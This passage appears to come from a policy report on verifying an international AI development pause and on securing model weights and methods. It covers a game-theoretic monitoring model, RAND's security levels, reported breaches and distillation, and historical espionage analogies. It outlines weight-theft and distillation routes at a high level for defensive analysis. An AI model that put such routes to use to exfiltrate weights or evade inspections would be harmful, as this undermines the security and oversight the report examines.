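Here *m* is the average number of discoveries a month that inspectors would make while a country was cheating, and *w* is in months. To reach 32 per cent, *mw* has to be at least 0.383. Since the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept monitoring that costs it more than 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 0.056. The window *w* must then be at least 6.89 months.

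In the main example, the window is the time the follower would need to catch up. This window shrinks as both countries keep adding chips during the pause.

| Months into the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most both will pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 120% |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If the leader needed two months to restart its research, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same safety research, and they could verify this, cooperation would last until month 25.5.

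These dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides two of the main values behind the payoffs, and the other national values are also illustrative. Under the higher risks from the takeoff scenario itself, a race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, the pause is worth so little to both countries that it lasts only 0.1 months. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in its main example the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends.

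The general mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates. Forethought raises a similar concern about Plan A, under which the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calculates that a runaway improvement in AI that would take a year in 2030 could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, when detecting a violation within a few days would be far too slow.

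Forethought would start by stopping the growth of computing power while letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, freezing compute would stop the clock. Inspectors could check the freeze at a few chip factories, but the freeze would be expensive for the chip industry and would leave better algorithms as the main danger.

### Two national projects or many companies

More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower in Gan's model had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Preventing a breakout would then take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the assumed cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

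If both countries had equally good models, even a brief secret advance would put the country that cheated ahead. How long they could cooperate would then depend on how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement could start if a six-month lead were enough, but if it took 12 months, cooperation could last until month 12.4.

Two national projects would currently be closer to Gan's main example, because the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Under Plan A, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 per cent to 20 per cent. Narrowing the gap may make the deal fairer and more attractive to China, but it also leaves less time to respond to a breakout.

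Gan's game has only two players, so it applies less directly to a pause among many companies. The leading American companies are close rivals, which suggests they would have little time to respond to one another. However, a government could monitor them more easily than it could monitor a foreign state. It could demand records from the cloud companies that own the chips, question staff under oath, and protect those who report a breach.

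It could also punish a cheat, whereas the countries in Gan's model can only respond by restarting the race. If a fine cut a caught cheat's payoff from 1.0 to zero, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 22 per cent.

| Structure | Checking declared work | Finding hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Network of separate laboratories | More sites and records to inspect | Hard for one member to hide from its government and the owners of its chips |
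| National champion | One company's records, though it may use many sites | Harder if the government wants to protect the company |
| Single centralised laboratory | One chain of command and one list of jobs | Hardest if the state runs a second project under military secrecy |

A company that wanted to cheat would have to deceive its own government as well as its rivals. A state could use secrecy laws, military land and its intelligence services to hide a project. Two centralised laboratories would need fewer routine inspectors than ten companies, but each country would therefore have to spend more on searching the other's territory. If either refused access to its military bases, the other would have to rely on satellites, electricity records and defectors to monitor them.

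## Keeping models and methods from leaking during a pause

Even if inspectors confirm that every party has stopped, a developer outside the pause can catch up by copying what the others have already built, and a party inside it could cheat the same way. Stealing a finished model requires no training run, so inspectors who count chips and read electricity meters would not detect it.

### Five ways to copy a frontier developer

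The quickest way for a model to leak is for someone to get hold of its weights. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

Stolen methods take longer to use than stolen models but can be worth more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots much more helpful. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run and would still have needed chips, data and engineers, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

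Developers can also copy models and methods by distillation, by hiring a rival's staff, or by reading and downloading what others publish. A pause affects each route differently.

| Route | What the copier gets | What a pause cuts off | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A working model | Stronger models to steal | All existing models, including unreleased ones |
| Stolen methods | Help in building better models | New methods, if the pause covers research | Secret methods already in use |
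| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | Stronger models to learn from | Models still on sale |
| Staff who move | Methods and experience | Very little, and idle staff may be likelier to leave | Whatever they know |
| Open publication | Free weights or methods | New releases by the paused developers | Anything people have already downloaded |

Existing secrets also keep their value longer during a pause. In a race, a stolen model is out of date within months. If the leading developers have stopped, an attacker who needs a year to break in still gets one of the best models in the world.

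### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 specialists and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The report also defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should be able to stop.

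| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of defence |
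| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, with supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve with existing technology and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. A first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but its requirements are much harder to meet than to write down.

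RAND's specialists largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough to protect against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit of a few tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

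### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Both companies can probably keep out criminals, but not skilled hackers working for a government.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic's own risk report in August treated sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Another assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3.

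Methods and access to models have proved easier to obtain than weights. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code while testing its defences. A spy could have taken the same route. At Anthropic, a few contractors at outside companies used a flaw to gain unauthorised access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. Contractors like these do not appear in a company's staff numbers, so those numbers understate how many people it has to protect itself against.

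The companies are trying to improve their security by recruiting people who have worked against foreign spies (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that they would also have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can see. These measures could slow the development of new models (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*), which explains why companies in a race put them off.

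### Whether one laboratory is easier to protect

An organisation's attack surface is all the points where an attacker might get in. Merging three laboratories would leave one security system to attack instead of three, but would not necessarily reduce the number of people who could leak something.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of three laboratories gives 1,000 people access to its weights, and that a merged laboratory gives access to all 3,000. In a year, attackers have a 10 per cent chance of breaching each security system. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights, whether for money, out of conviction or by losing a password. If all these events are independent, the probability of at least one theft with *k* systems and *n* people is

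1 − 0.9ᵏ × 0.9999ⁿ

The second row of the table assumes better security, with a 5 per cent chance of breaching each system and a tenth as many people with access. The last column doubles every attacker's chances, because a merged laboratory would be a more valuable target and states would try harder.

| | Three laboratories | One merged laboratory | One merged laboratory, attackers twice as successful |
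|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people with access in total | 46% | 33% | 56% |
| 300 people with access, better systems | 17% | 8% | 15% |

The merger makes theft less likely if attackers behave as before. If they become twice as successful, it makes theft more likely in the first row and only slightly less likely in the second. Better security at three separate laboratories helps far more than merging alone. The percentages are invented, and the example counts any theft as a failure, however much the thief takes. A thief who broke into a merged laboratory could take all three companies' models and methods at once, rather than just one company's. Separate companies also often use the same software and cloud providers, so their risks are not fully independent and the advantage of merging is smaller than the table suggests.

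Forethought expects a single project to have more money for security and closer help from the government, but points out that the government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. A merger might also provoke attacks earlier, before the new laboratory's defences were ready. Forethought therefore thinks centralising could do more to keep models away from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

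Government protection also has limits. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese intrusions into several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers used an AI tool called Artex, which automates attacks and can target many organisations at once. If such tools let attackers target every laboratory at once, separate companies would lose some of the safety they get from dividing an attacker's attention.

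### The spies at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had many of the protections that people propose for a central AI laboratory. The Army put it on a remote mesa in New Mexico, fenced and guarded it, and censored the mail. Most workers elsewhere in the Manhattan Project knew only what their own task required. At least four people at Los Alamos still passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, volunteered information in late 1944 while on leave in New York. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts of the explosive system to a network run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three knew that the others were spying, so Soviet scientists could check their accounts against each other, and catching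 one spy would not have exposed the rest. Historians did not identify a fourth spy, an Army engineer called Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

Guards and fences could not stop people who were allowed to know the secret from passing it on. British officials had cleared Klaus Fuchs, and General Groves accepted their assurance. An AI project with several member countries would likewise depend on the least careful country's checks.

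Compartments limited some of the damage. Greenglass's narrow job meant he could offer only crude sketches, while Fuchs and Hall understood much more of the design. But Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across divisions, because they needed one another's results. A central AI laboratory would face the same choice between limiting leaks and letting researchers share results. Strict compartments would also make it harder for staff to recognise dangers, as happened at Oak Ridge.

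Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless make compartments the main defence for AI methods. They list 44 ways for methods to leak, and their experts rated human failings a serious risk whatever the kind of attacker. An important idea can be short enough for an employee to give away in a phone call or at a party. Even a fairly secure laboratory that protects its weights well might therefore protect its methods badly.

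The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The Soviet Union had the main features of the design by 1945, but still had to find uranium and build reactors. A country that stole AI methods would similarly need chips before it could use them, but one that stole a model's weights could run the model without that delay on chips it already had.

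Putting the scientists behind one fence at Los Alamos was not enough to keep the secret, even in wartime. This does not prove that a scattered project would have kept it better, because the Soviet Union also had sources in Britain and a spy at Oak Ridge.

### What biologists publish and what they guard

Biology laboratories share most of their findings but restrict access to dangerous samples. In the United States, the FBI checks each person before they may handle restricted germs and toxins, and a laboratory needs approval before sending them to another. A federated AI network could similarly share safety research while each member guards its own weights.

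Both viruses and model weights are easy to copy once somebody has them. A thief can take a tiny sample without removing a vial and grow a large stock from it, so counting vials offers limited protection. Background checks can fail too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

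Publishing can also weaken control of the samples. In 2017, a Canadian team led by David Evans announced that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The team used a published genetic sequence and did not need a sample of the virus. AI developers who publish their methods similarly help others train a comparable model without stealing weights. But the horsepox project reportedly cost about $100,000, whereas frontier training needs thousands of scarce chips. Sharing methods while guarding weights is therefore safest when inspectors can keep track of the chips.

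### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

A company can distil a rival's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, without having to break into anything. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

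Chinese officials had already answered this kind of complaint in talks in July, when they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers do often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not itself illegal. However, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its controls.

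Sources disagree about how much China depends on distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip rules could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its estimate combines both measures, so it is weak evidence of what stopping distillation alone would achieve.

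Distillation could continue during a pause on training if companies kept selling their existing models. The AI Futures Project's proposed compute minimums could make it easier, because companies would have more chips to serve customers, including disguised competitors. But distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because a follower has less to learn from a model as the follower approaches the model's level.

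Companies could check customers' identities and limit how many questions each account may ask. They would have to do so together, since a distiller can turn to whichever company has the weakest checks. The risk depends on who can use the models rather than how many laboratories build them. A central laboratory that sold nothing to the public would avoid the problem, but one that sold its models widely would be as exposed as any company.

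### Using a pause to improve security

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because, as in Gan's scenario, the follower would have less to copy. The project also argues that a pause could lengthen the American lead, because companies that slowed down and spent the time on security might keep their next models to themselves. If they instead race to superhuman AI with their present security, China might steal it soon after they build it.

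Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and China would close that gap at a steady rate over a year-long pause. A six-month pause would then reduce the lead to three months. Without a pause, China steals the next important model with probability *q*, which would eliminate the lead, so the expected lead is 6(1 − *q*) months. Even if the six-month pause made later theft impossible, it would increase the expected lead only if *q* were above 50 per cent. If a 20 per cent chance of theft remained, *q* would have to be above 60 per cent. A three-month pause would leave a lead of four and a half months, so if it made later theft impossible, it would increase the expected lead if *q* were above 25 per cent.

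The argument is therefore strongest when the pause is short and security is very poor, but a short pause leaves little time to improve security. Companies could quickly reduce the number of people with access to weights, but RAND expects some of the work for level 5, such as redesigning data centres, to take years. Attackers would also keep working during the pause, against models that were no longer changing.

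China might catch up sooner than the estimate suggests. If its researchers rely less on American work than the AI Futures Project believes, they would slow down less when that work stopped. They might also have stolen methods they have not yet had the chips to use.

Companies could improve security without pausing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that they could do much more and should be required to. A legal requirement on every American company would stop them from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting security, though it would still slow them relative to China. Isolating a network or cutting off staff access would disrupt less research during a pause, when the largest training runs have already stopped.

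The case for better security would hold even if China joined the pause. The United States would have less reason to protect a lead, but it would still need to keep criminals and other states from stealing a model that neither country could safely control once it was stolen. Both governments would also have to admit inspectors to the sites they were securing, so they would need to agree on what inspectors may see before tightening access for everyone else.
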